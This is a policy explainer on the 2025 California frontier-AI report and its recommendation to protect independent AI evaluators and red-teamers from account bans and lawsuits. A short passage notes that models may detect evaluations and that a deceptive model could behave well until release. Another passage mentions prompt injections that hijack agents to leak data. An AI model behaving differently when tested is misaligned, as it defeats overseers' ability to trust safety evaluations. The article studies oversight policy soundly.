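# The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy and Safe Harbors for Third-Party AI Evaluators

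## What is the California report, and what is a safe harbor for AI evaluators?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, gives policy advice on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A working group convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released it on 17 June 2025. The group recommended, among other things, that people outside the AI companies test these models for risks, and that these testers have a safe harbor. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that testers who act in good faith and keep to stated conditions will not lose their accounts or face a lawsuit.

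On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California Governor's Office (2025) said the law builds on the report's recommendations, but the act gives outside researchers no safe harbor. The full text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects some employees who report dangers and requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It does not address bans or lawsuits against evaluators.

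### From the veto to the final report

The California report grew out of the veto of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that the Legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and retain an outside auditor to check that they complied. A new state board would have overseen the scheme. If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, the developer could have been penalized up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat offense.

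Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and what decisions it made. He wrote that California might well need its own rules, but that they "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", roughly a study of what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading. He nevertheless agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

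In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any implication that the bill had no empirical basis, saying that some of the leading minds in AI had crafted it. He added that the veto left the companies under no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three people to supply the missing analysis: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. He asked them to help the state develop "workable guardrails", with a focus on the capabilities and risks of frontier models (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and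 responsible AI*, 2024). Li had criticised SB 1047 (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

The three became co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and scholars from their institutions did much of the writing. In December 2024 they published *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), which scheduled a draft for the first quarter of 2025, followed by a round of comments and a final report by summer "for the Governor and Legislature's consideration".

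The draft appeared as planned on 18 March 2025, after two dozen reviewers had read it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In its release, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), the California Governor's Office invited academics, experts and other stakeholders to comment by 8 April.

Early reactions to the draft were mixed. CalMatters, a Californian news site, quoted a computer industry lobbyist who praised how carefully the group had surveyed existing law. It also quoted Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the advocacy group California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who thought the draft mostly recommended that California wait and see. Wiener said his office was already considering which recommendations to put into SB 53, his new, smaller bill.

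The group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, businesses and civil society organisations. It had promised not to attribute comments to individuals, so readers of the final report can see what changed but not who asked for it. For example, the group added newer evidence of risk and sharpened its criticism of rules that depend only on the amount of computing used in training. It also clarified that the safe harbor it had in mind was for researchers, not AI companies, since the term is easily misunderstood.

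The final version of the report came out during a dispute over whether states should regulate AI at all. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented it as California's response to a federal spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

### What standing the report has

The report created no new duties for developers, and neither Newsom nor the Legislature had to follow it. The co-leads and the scholars who helped them wrote in their independent capacity, and the report does not represent the position of Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. Bommasani and colleagues state that they argue neither for nor against any particular bill. They offer principles that officials "could consider" when drafting laws. They left out whole subjects, such as the effect of AI on jobs and the environmental impact of data centers.

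Any influence the report has comes from the governor who requested it and the legislators who read it. As SB 53 neared its final vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in one place as seeking to implement the report's recommendations and in another, more accurately, as incorporating "some of" them.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy sums up its approach as "trust but verify". The trust rests on developers knowing more about their own models than anyone else does, so policy should draw on that knowledge and make more of it public, including where the training data came from, how the company handles safety and security, what it tested before release, and how people use the model afterwards. To verify what the company says, outside evaluators can test the model, and employees can report misconduct if the law protects them from retaliation.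 After release, a government system for reporting adverse events can collect cases of actual harm. The report argues that outside testing is essential because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a technology that is spreading so fast.

### Who does the testing

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or will do. Much of it takes the form of red teaming, in which the tester deliberately tries to make the system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. Bommasani and colleagues sort evaluations by the tester's relation to the developer, meaning the company that trained the model:

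- First-party evaluation is the developer's own testing.
- Second-party evaluation is testing by a contractor of the developer.
- Third-party evaluation is testing by people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer.

Third-party evaluators may still be the developer's customers. A researcher who buys a subscription has accepted a contract, but the developer does not pay for the research and has no say in what the researcher looks for or publishes. A contractor lacks this independence, however honest and skilled. The contractor also has the developer's permission to run the tests, so it has little need of a safe harbor, unlike evaluators the developer did not invite.

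A compliance audit differs from an evaluation. In an audit, an outside firm hired by the developer checks whether the developer follows its own safety rules. The firm could do much of this from internal records, without testing the model. People tend to call such a firm a "third party" even though the developer pays it, which makes audits easy to confuse with independent evaluations. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits of this kind from 2030, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented them as a way to implement the working group's advice on third-party assessment. Some people who commented on the draft report also wrote "audit" where the draft used "evaluation". Audits can't replace independent evaluations, and a state could require every developer to hire an auditor without giving independent researchers any more protection.

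### One researcher, one account

The terms of service, the contract a user accepts in order to use a model, expose evaluators to risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which the working group drew on for its recommendation, explains how the contract works. The contract includes a usage policy, which lists what users may not do with the model and usually forbids much more than the law does. A user who violates the policy breaches the contract, and the company can respond by closing the account or suing.

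Suppose a university researcher pays for an ordinary chatbot account to study how often the chatbot gives instructions for self-harm when a user presents the request as fiction. She writes several hundred such requests and records the answers. The usage policy forbids users to seek that kind of content, so every one of her requests violates it. In the company's monitoring, her account looks much like that of someone who wants the instructions.

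The company may now suspend her account or sue her. A suspension, perhaps without warning or explanation, would end the study and any other research that needed the same model. Opening a new account may not be easy if the company has also blocked her email address and credit card. If the company sues, it may rely on the contract itself, but Longpre and colleagues also point to two federal statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986, allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or beyond what they were authorized to do. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who get around the technical locks on copyrighted works. How the anti-hacking law applies to a cleverly worded prompt is a complicated legal question, and a researcher facing these risks without a lawyer may choose a safer topic.

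Longpre and colleagues therefore split the safe harbor into two promises.

Under the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research. It agrees to treat the research as authorized under the anti-hacking law, to make no claim under the copyright statute, and to waive, only for that research, the parts of its terms that would forbid it.

Under the technical safe harbor, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts that researchers use in good faith, to offer a transparent appeal when it does restrict an account, and to reinstate any researcher it penalised by mistake.

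Neither promise fully protects a researcher on its own. A company that makes only the legal promise can't sue her but can still suspend her account early in the study, while one that makes only the technical promise has to leave her account open but may threaten legal action when she publishes.

Both promises come with conditions that the proposal borrows from computer security, where some companies have long made similar commitments to well-meaning hackers. Researchers must test only the systems in scope, avoid harming other users and leave those users' data alone. They must also report a flaw to those who can fix it before making it public, a practice called responsible disclosure. The usual waiting period in security work is 90 days. Anyone who ignores these rules gets no protection, so in principle the safe harbor does not cover people who only pretend to do research.

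Someone has to decide whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the sole judge, since it has an obvious interest in the answer. This is easier to manage in a lawsuit, where the researcher can justify her conduct in court, than in an account suspension, where the company has to act against misuse before anyone has held a hearing. The paper proposes two solutions for accounts. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, though this works poorly if companies pick only a few friendly partners. Alternatively, an independently reviewed appeal could restore accounts after the fact, though the researcher would already have lost some weeks.

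A company can also waive only its own claims. Its promise does not bind prosecutors, and some of what a red-teamer might get a model to produce, especially certain images, is illegal to produce in some places regardless of purpose. Protection from prosecution has to come from government, either by statute or by a declared policy such as the US Department of Justice's 2022 policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research.

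A safe harbor also does not give evaluators internal access to the company's systems. The researcher in the example sees what every paying customer sees, but not the model's internal workings or unreleased versions. Bommasani and colleagues note that several forms of safety research depend on the deeper inspection that is possible when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The safe harbor addresses a different problem. Bommasani and colleagues write that most major models are already available to the public in some form, and that the key challenge is whether evaluators have permission to test them for risks.

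## What does the report argue, and how far does its endorsement go?

The report argues for outside testing, and for protecting the people who do it, in less than two pages of section 3.2. The argument follows a discussion of what developers should disclose, and it starts from the point that a company can publish only what it knows, so outsiders have to add their own evidence.

The report's history chapter makes a different argument for outside checks. Tobacco and oil companies knew much about the harm their products did and misled the public about it. A legally protected employee, or an auditor with the right to read internal files, might have exposed them. But internal files don't reveal flaws that the developer has never noticed. Finding those flaws takes many people trying many things. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI developers,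 but some commenters on the draft still found the comparison unfair because AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily.

### Three strengths and a race to the top

Section 3.2 credits third-party evaluators with scale, diversity and independence.

The report says that thousands of people are willing to test models for risks, far more than developers employ or hire. This supports only open testing, because an audit adds only one team. The people willing to test may also not be skilled. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by AI developers, considers outside assessors particularly helpful in highly specialized or classified areas, where the developer may lack data or expertise. Many subscribers could test how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager in forty languages, but few could judge whether its advice on growing a virus would work.

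The argument from diversity is that developers' staff often differ from the people their models harm most, so testers from other places, backgrounds and disciplines will notice problems the staff miss. A developer could get some of this diversity by hiring a wider range of contractors, but it would still decide what they look for.

Compliance audits aren't independent, since the developer pays for them. A government institute could count as independent, and so could a university researcher with a chatbot subscription. But if the company can close the researcher's account whenever it likes, she has a reason to go easy on it. A safe harbor would protect her from that pressure, so she could be independent in practice.

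Bommasani and colleagues also argue that developers can benefit from publishing their safety measures and having outsiders verify them. A careful company can then prove that it is careful and may reduce its exposure to lawsuits, and careless companies become easier to spot. The report calls this a "race to the top". For this to work, customers and regulators need results they can compare, which means running the same tests on every model. Uninvited researchers rarely do that, because they test what interests them on the models they can afford. Auditors or a public institute would be better suited to it, and the report suggests that states use the expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardized evaluations.

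Uninvited testing could even distort competition between developers. A developer that welcomes researchers will probably have more of its flaws published than one that bans them, and so may look less safe. A rule that protected researchers whichever company's models they tested would reduce this disadvantage, but voluntary promises leave it in place.

The report's argument therefore supports both open testing and formal checks, and its vocabulary barely distinguishes them. Section 3.2 moves from "evaluation" to "verification", and other chapters mention "third-party auditing". Readers of the draft could find support in it for what they already favored. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in its comment *California's AI Working Group Report is good*, took the point to be verification of developers' safety claims. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replied that many of the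 recommendations matched what it already did, and mentioned the third-party testing that supplements its internal tests. It did not mention protection for testers it had not invited.

### Access and permission

The report has a separate paragraph on uninvited testers, headed "Researcher protections", which treats lack of permission as a bigger obstacle than lack of access. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.3 or pay to send requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the threat of a ban or a lawsuit can deter people from testing these models, even if the company never carries it out.

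A researcher who runs Llama on her own computer needs only the promise not to sue, because she has no account for Meta to suspend. If she tests GPT-4o, she also needs protection for her account.

The report's focus on permission suits research that an ordinary subscriber can do, but some research needs more than permission. The report's introduction cites new evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Tests may then understate the danger, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings.

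### What "indemnify" might mean

The report's remedy comes from a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbor. Bommasani and colleagues write that such a safe harbor, like those for cybersecurity testers, would "indemnify public interest safety research".

To indemnify someone is to promise to cover their losses or liabilities. If a developer sues the researcher and wins $50,000, a third party that has indemnified her pays the $50,000 and perhaps her legal fees. The developer can still sue her and win.

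It is unclear who would offer this indemnity. A developer that agreed to repay whatever it won from an evaluator would have no reason to sue, and could more simply promise not to. The state could pay, but the report proposes no fund. An indemnity would also do little for an evaluator whose account is suspended, because money paid later would not restart the study.

The report more likely refers to one or both of two other protections. Immunity from suit would let a court dismiss the developer's claim, so there would be nothing to repay. A ban on retaliation would forbid the developer from punishing the researcher for her work, for example by closing her account. The report's next section proposes this second protection for employees who report misconduct.

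The comparable protections in cybersecurity also aim to keep testers out of legal trouble rather than pay for it afterwards. They include the Justice Department's 2022 policy and an industry framework from HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding flaws. HackerOne now offers a similar framework for AI research, according to CyberScoop, a security news site.

The choice of word matters for anyone drafting a bill. A statute that only indemnified researchers would leave developers free to ban them.

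### Protection for whom?

In footnote 4 of the report, the working group clarifies that its safe harbor is for researchers, not developers. "Safe harbor" is a general legal term for a rule that spares people from liability if they meet certain conditions.

Under a developer safe harbor, an AI company that met set standards would escape some liability for harm its model caused, so people the model injured could no longer win certain lawsuits. Under a researcher safe harbor, the company gives up legal claims against researchers. A legislator could support either one and oppose the other, and the footnote takes no position on protecting developers. The report also uses the term in another sense in its chapter on adverse events, where "safe harbors" are among the incentives that might persuade people to report accidents.

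### Telling those who can fix a flaw

The report pairs protection for researchers with responsible disclosure. It raises the questions of which models evaluators should test and how much notice they should give developers before publishing, but answers them only in outline. According to the report, general information about a risk can be public, especially if other models have already shown the same risk. The details of a specific vulnerability call for advance notice, but the report doesn't set a waiting period.

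The report is more definite about who needs to hear about a flaw. If an image generator readily produces synthetic images of child sexual abuse, the suppliers of its training data should check whether their collections contain real ones, and companies that build on the generator should check their own products. Models from different developers can also share a flaw. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) often works on several of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want a system that sends each finding to everyone who may have to act on it, and suggest that it could later carry reports of adverse events.

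Safe harbors that companies promise one at a time also give only partial protection to researchers who study shared flaws. To find out whether a jailbreak works on five companies' models, a researcher has to try it on all five. If only three of the companies have promised her a safe harbor, she may lose her accounts with the other two.

### What changed after the March draft

The draft already included the safe harbor. In comments that April, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, called the safe harbor and the policies on responsible disclosure an important step. But it objected that the draft left out "a crucial class of independent assessments", those third parties carry out before a model's release, and asked the group to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified evaluators early access.

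The final report recommends that developers disclose how much time and access outside testers had before release, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. This would help readers judge the tests that take place, but Section 3.2 gives developers no particular incentive to allow them. Early access also fits awkwardly with the report's definition of a third party, since an evaluator can hardly get an unreleased model without some agreement with the developer.

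According to the working group's summary of the feedback, other commenters called third-party evaluation an immature field with few standards and a weak science of measurement, and said that evaluators face barriers to access. The group did not answer these points individually. It said it held different views on many of the critiques it had received, but that they deserved continued public discussion.

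The report's listed revisions partly address the complaint about standards by adding a passage on how states could use existing technical expertise. The group also put more emphasis on incentives for everyone involved in oversight, and the final text names third-party auditors among them. Both additions help formal, organised assessment more than uninvited testing. The only listed change to the safe harbor is the clarification in footnote 4.

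### How strong the endorsement is

The report calls third-party risk assessment "essential" but uses milder language about the safe harbor. Key Principle 6, at the front of the report, names third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. It adds that safe harbors for evaluators can reveal more than developers disclose themselves. Section 3.2 describes what a safe harbor would achieve. Neither passage tells the Legislature to create one or says whether a voluntary promise from each company would be enough.

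The report uses firmer language elsewhere. It uses "we recommend" when advising policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of earlier technologies, and again when advising them to choose thresholds that match a law's purpose.

Lawyers who summarised the final report disagreed about how strongly it endorses a safe harbor. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, wrote that the report recommends that policymakers provide safe harbors. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a reprint of an article by Jason Loring of the law firm Jones Walker, says it "implicitly calls for" one. Loring's wording is closer to the text. The report plainly favours a safe harbor, which it presents as the remedy for a problem it describes and to which it raises no objection, but it does not advise anyone to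 enact one. By comparison, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the Longpre paper, says a safe harbor "should be a top priority for policymakers".

A casual reader could miss the safe harbor idea. CalMatters (2025) summarized the draft as four suggestions, which included having an independent outside party evaluate advanced models but did not include the safe harbor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the site that the draft was progress but needed "more specific proposals".

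A legislator who wanted to write the safe harbor into law would still have to make several decisions, including who qualifies. "Public interest safety research" could cover a professor, a journalist or a teenager skilled at jailbreaks, and perhaps also a company that hopes to embarrass a competitor. A law that protected only accredited institutions would be easier to administer but would lose much of the scale that the report describes as a benefit.

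The law would also have to define which conduct it protects, since typing several hundred prompts by hand differs from running millions of automated requests or trying to extract other customers' data. The Longpre paper proposes conditions for protection, but the California report does not say which ones it endorses.

A state safe harbor would remove only part of researchers' legal risk unless developers also waived their federal claims. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from NTIA, a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, lists claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and circumventing terms of service, for example by scraping data. California could limit the contract terms that developers enforce against researchers and amend its own computer-crime statute, but it cannot change federal anti-hacking and copyright laws.

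The report also does not say who would enforce the protection. The attorney general could act against a developer that bans researchers, or the researchers could sue, but both routes are slow for someone who loses their account mid-study.

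## How strong is the evidence behind the recommendation?

There is good evidence that companies' terms forbid much of what safety testers do, but far less on how often companies punish testers or how much research the fear of punishment prevents. The California report supports its safe harbor recommendation with three publications and an open letter, all from the same small group of researchers.

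### The works the report cites

Bommasani and colleagues write that "prior work documents" how companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who expose safety flaws. For this claim, they quote the opening sentence of *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a short policy memo in which Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urge Congress to protect such researchers. The memo supports that sentence with no count of bans and no survey. Its only figure comes from the Longpre paper, which the report cites separately.

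The claim that terms of service often prohibit safety research has firmer support. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, read the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 prohibited uses. Most of these rules forbid users to generate certain kinds of content, whatever their reason. A tester's risk therefore depends on the company and the topic. Of the 30 policies, 26 explicitly ban disinformation and only seven mention weapons, although all 30 ban content that breaks the law. Klyman relies on the Longpre paper for the finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

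The proposal comes from Longpre and colleagues' paper, which combines a reading of seven companies' policies with their own experience as red-teamers and a legal argument. The paper later appeared at a machine learning conference as a position paper, a format meant for arguing a case.

The same researchers released the open letter alongside the paper. ARVA, a nonprofit that works on AI flaws, backed the letter, and one of its members had helped write it. The more than 350 signatures show that many people who know the field want a safe harbor, but they don't show how many of the signers have lost an account.

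Kevin Klyman is an author of all three publications. Two authors of the California report, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, also co-wrote the Longpre paper with 21 others. In its chapter on adverse events, the report discloses that some of its authors wrote an earlier recommendation that it draws on. Section 3.2 has no such disclosure about the safe harbor.

Some of the same people wrote the report and the Longpre paper, so the report's endorsement is not independent support for the paper. Some overlap is likely because few people study this subject, and it doesn't make the claims wrong. Anyone can check what a company's terms say by reading them.

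The shared authorship may also explain the California report's puzzling use of "indemnify". The March 2024 preprint contains the phrase "indemnifying public interest safety research", and the report uses almost the same wording. *Position* (Longpre et al., 2024), the conference version of the preprint, had by then changed "indemnifying" to "protecting". This supports the reading that nobody meant a compensation fund.

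### Seven companies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. They checked, among other things, whether each company protected researchers from legal action and let users appeal when it enforced its usage policy against them.

| Company | Protection for researchers | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research", with unclear limits | Yes |
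| Anthropic | Security research only; company judges good faith | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only; company judges good faith | None found |
| Cohere | Permission for adversarial tests, with a duty to report harmful outputs | None found |
| Google | None found | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

OpenAI added model safety research to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the paper, so at least one company changed its policy when researchers asked. But OpenAI did not reply when the researchers wrote to ask how its usage policy treated research.

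This comparison is the strongest part of the paper because it includes links to the policies compared. It shows that researchers could rarely know in advance whether a test was allowed, but it can't show what companies did when they caught someone breaking the rules.

### Suspensions, lawsuits and fear

To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper gives no numbers and withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers behaved reasonably or how many got their accounts back.

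The one case it describes involves Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney's image generator had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It also changed its terms to threaten users whose copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The case shows that a company can use its terms against a critic. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would treat someone testing for dangerous medical advice, because the finding would not expose the company to the same copyright claims.

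The paper names no AI company that has sued a good-faith safety tester. Its closest example comes from a copyright case that the New York Times brought against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence. There is better evidence that companies ban testers than that they sue them, though the threat of a lawsuit can still deter people.

Longpre et al. base their account of how research is affected on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They report that many researchers wait for someone else to test a sensitive topic first. Some choose less sensitive subjects, such as text rather than images, or share serious findings only with close contacts. Longpre et al. admit that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people who never started. That omission could hide much of the harm. The sample could also exaggerate the harm,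 because people who campaign for a safe harbor may be more likely than most to have had trouble with a company.

There is also some evidence that enforcement is light. Longpre and colleagues themselves call OpenAI's enforcement "often lax" and cite dozens of published studies that bypassed models' safeguards. If bans were common, one might expect fewer such studies. Klyman also notes that Google had disclosed taking no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

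Klyman and colleagues reply that much of the published work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they test. Longpre made a similar point in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adding that less prominent researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies. That is plausible, but a safe harbor would not address the worry about jobs, because it would not require companies to hire their critics.

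Better data would help settle the question. Klyman suggests surveying users about enforcement or asking them to donate their chat logs. A survey could also ask researchers which studies they abandoned and why. The California report cites no such data, so the "suppressive effects" it describes are real but of unknown size.

### Who would count as acting in good faith

The Longpre proposal takes its definition of good faith from the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research. The tester must access a system solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The proposal extends this definition to testing for any model behavior that a company's usage policy forbids.

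A researcher who comes across private data must also stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. The company promises not to block research merely because the results might hurt its interests. If someone else sues the researcher, the company also promises to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

The paper's appendix outlines a registration system to help companies judge whether a researcher is acting in good faith before they suspend her account. Before starting, the researcher files a form listing her institution, topics and timetable. If the company's monitoring later flags her account, staff look up the form and check whether a recognized institution supports her, whether her violations match her stated plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. If the company suspends her anyway, it should settle her appeal within a set time, such as 30 days.

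This would make it harder to pass off an attack as research. However, it fits poorly with the paper's principle that protection should depend on what people do rather than who they are. An independent artist like Southen might well fail the first check. The paper suggests including nonprofits as well as universities, and letting the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers access to computing, help choose the institutions. More people could then qualify, but a freelancer would still need a sponsor.

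### The comparison with computer security

The California report compares its safe harbor to those that protect security testers. Those testers can rely on promises from companies, the Justice Department's policy, and an exemption from Section 1201, the copyright rule against breaking technical locks. None of these protections transfers easily to AI.

Company promises tend to cover traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to an account, rather than safety flaws, such as a chatbot explaining how to self-harm. The Justice Department's policy has a similar limit. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that its language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI.

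The copyright exemption is the one protection that AI researchers formally requested and did not get. A 2023 petition asked the US Copyright Office to exempt research on bias in generative AI. Longpre and colleagues supported an exemption that would also cover research on safety and trustworthiness, as did NTIA. According to Klyman and colleagues, Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported it too.

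The U.S. Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions from Section 1201 of the DMCA every three years and recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence supports it (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The request to exempt AI security research failed in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, found that the harms researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself.

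Some supporters welcomed the reasoning. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, describes it as clarifying that common AI testing techniques do not violate Section 1201. If so, a company that promises not to sue under that section gives up very little. The decision weakens the copyright part of the case for a safe harbor but strengthens the rest, because it attributes the problem to the companies' power over accounts, and an exemption would not have prevented any account bans.

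The analogy with computer security is weakest on companies' power to suspend accounts. A security tester can often buy a program and attack a copy on her own computer, where the seller can't lock her out. But a researcher testing a closed model such as ChatGPT needs the company's servers every time. So a promise not to suspend accounts matters more in AI than in much of computer security, and there is less experience of how to keep it.

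Security flaws also tend to have a definite fix, while a jailbreak may not, since a developer who blocks one wording may leave many others open. This makes it harder to say when a researcher has found something reportable and when it is safe to publish it.

### Misuse, dangerous findings and cost

The most obvious objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues rely on the conditions for protection to exclude them. But if a company hesitates before suspending someone who has registered as a researcher, an impostor has more time to misuse the system. Requiring registration and institutional backing reduces this risk but also excludes some honest testers. Longpre and colleagues concede that this trade-off needs more empirical study.

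Klyman and colleagues are less cautious. They tell Congress that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", since foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because publishing a jailbreak helps people who could never have found it themselves, even though a capable government might find it without help.

To limit the danger, the Longpre proposal relies on the usual 90-day wait before publication, or a longer one if publishing would break the law. That helps when the company can repair the flaw in time, but it helps less when a model's weights are public, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. For flaws that could help someone make a biological weapon, 90 days may be the wrong rule. The present uncertainty also does harm, because researchers who don't know what they may publish sometimes publish nothing,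 and other developers whose models have the same flaw never hear of it.

Companies would also have to pay people to review applications and appeals. Longpre and colleagues expect the universities that vet researchers to do much of this work and to answer for any misuse. They note that the University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But Klyman and colleagues report that many companies' lawyers are wary, and that several companies have said they won't change their policies until the government forces them to. The memo doesn't name these companies. If the account is accurate, it supports passing a statute, because voluntary promises would come mainly from the companies that testers have least reason to fear.

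### What companies have offered since

The largest developers have since opened more channels for outside testers, but in most of them the company chooses the topic or the tester.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public program that pays for reports of safety flaws (OpenAI 2026). One category covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, for example to leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular dangers. In one of these, the *Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI selects testers from a pool of applicants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement may be a sensible precaution with biological risks, but it puts testers under contract to the developer and restricts what they can publish, so the campaign is hardly the independent evaluation that the California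 report describes.

Anthropic's bug bounty policy on HackerOne likewise excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, though Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them. Under the policy, Anthropic has "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester has acted in good faith, the clause that Longpre and colleagues criticized in 2024. Anthropic also runs bounty programs for flaws in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. In a separate disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company, according to CyberScoop.

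A paid program rewards the findings a company wants, while a safe harbor protects people who look for something else. A researcher who studies how a chatbot answers suicidal teenagers might earn nothing from either company's bounty, but that would matter little if she could be sure of keeping her account.

The closest thing to a common standard is a safe harbor for AI research that HackerOne (2026) announced in January 2026. Any company can adopt it by promising not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims. HackerOne's examples of conduct that may fall outside the protection include withholding findings until someone pays and copying a model to build a competing product. The safe harbor covers only the adopting company's own systems, so researchers who compare models from several companies are not covered for those from companies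 that haven't adopted it. CyberScoop's article named no frontier developer that had signed up, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally controlled their research programs more tightly.

The European Union has gone further, at least in writing. In the safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code published in July 2025, developers promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must meet conditions similar to those in the Longpre proposal, including handling user data carefully and following the developer's disclosure procedure. The promise accompanies a commitment to give selected evaluators free access, so it is less clear whether it protects a subscriber who tests a model without being invited. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI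 signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

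## What became of the recommendation in SB 53 and later California bills?

Wiener amended SB 53 in July 2025, after the report came out, but neither that version nor the one Newsom signed in September included a safe harbor for uninvited researchers. The July version had rules about the outside testers a developer hires, but the Legislature dropped most of them in the last weeks before the final vote. California passed two more laws in 2026, both about auditors.

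### The July text

SB 53 predates the working group's final report. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that Wiener introduced the bill in January and that the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. He amended it on 8 July, three weeks after the report came out.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 8 July text would have required each large developer, then defined as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish a safety protocol. In it, the developer would have to explain how, and to what extent, it would use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It would also have to explain to what extent outsiders could reproduce the developer's own assessments.

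With each new model the developer would publish a transparency report. If a third party under contract had assessed the model, the report would give the results and state:

- how much time and access the third party had before release
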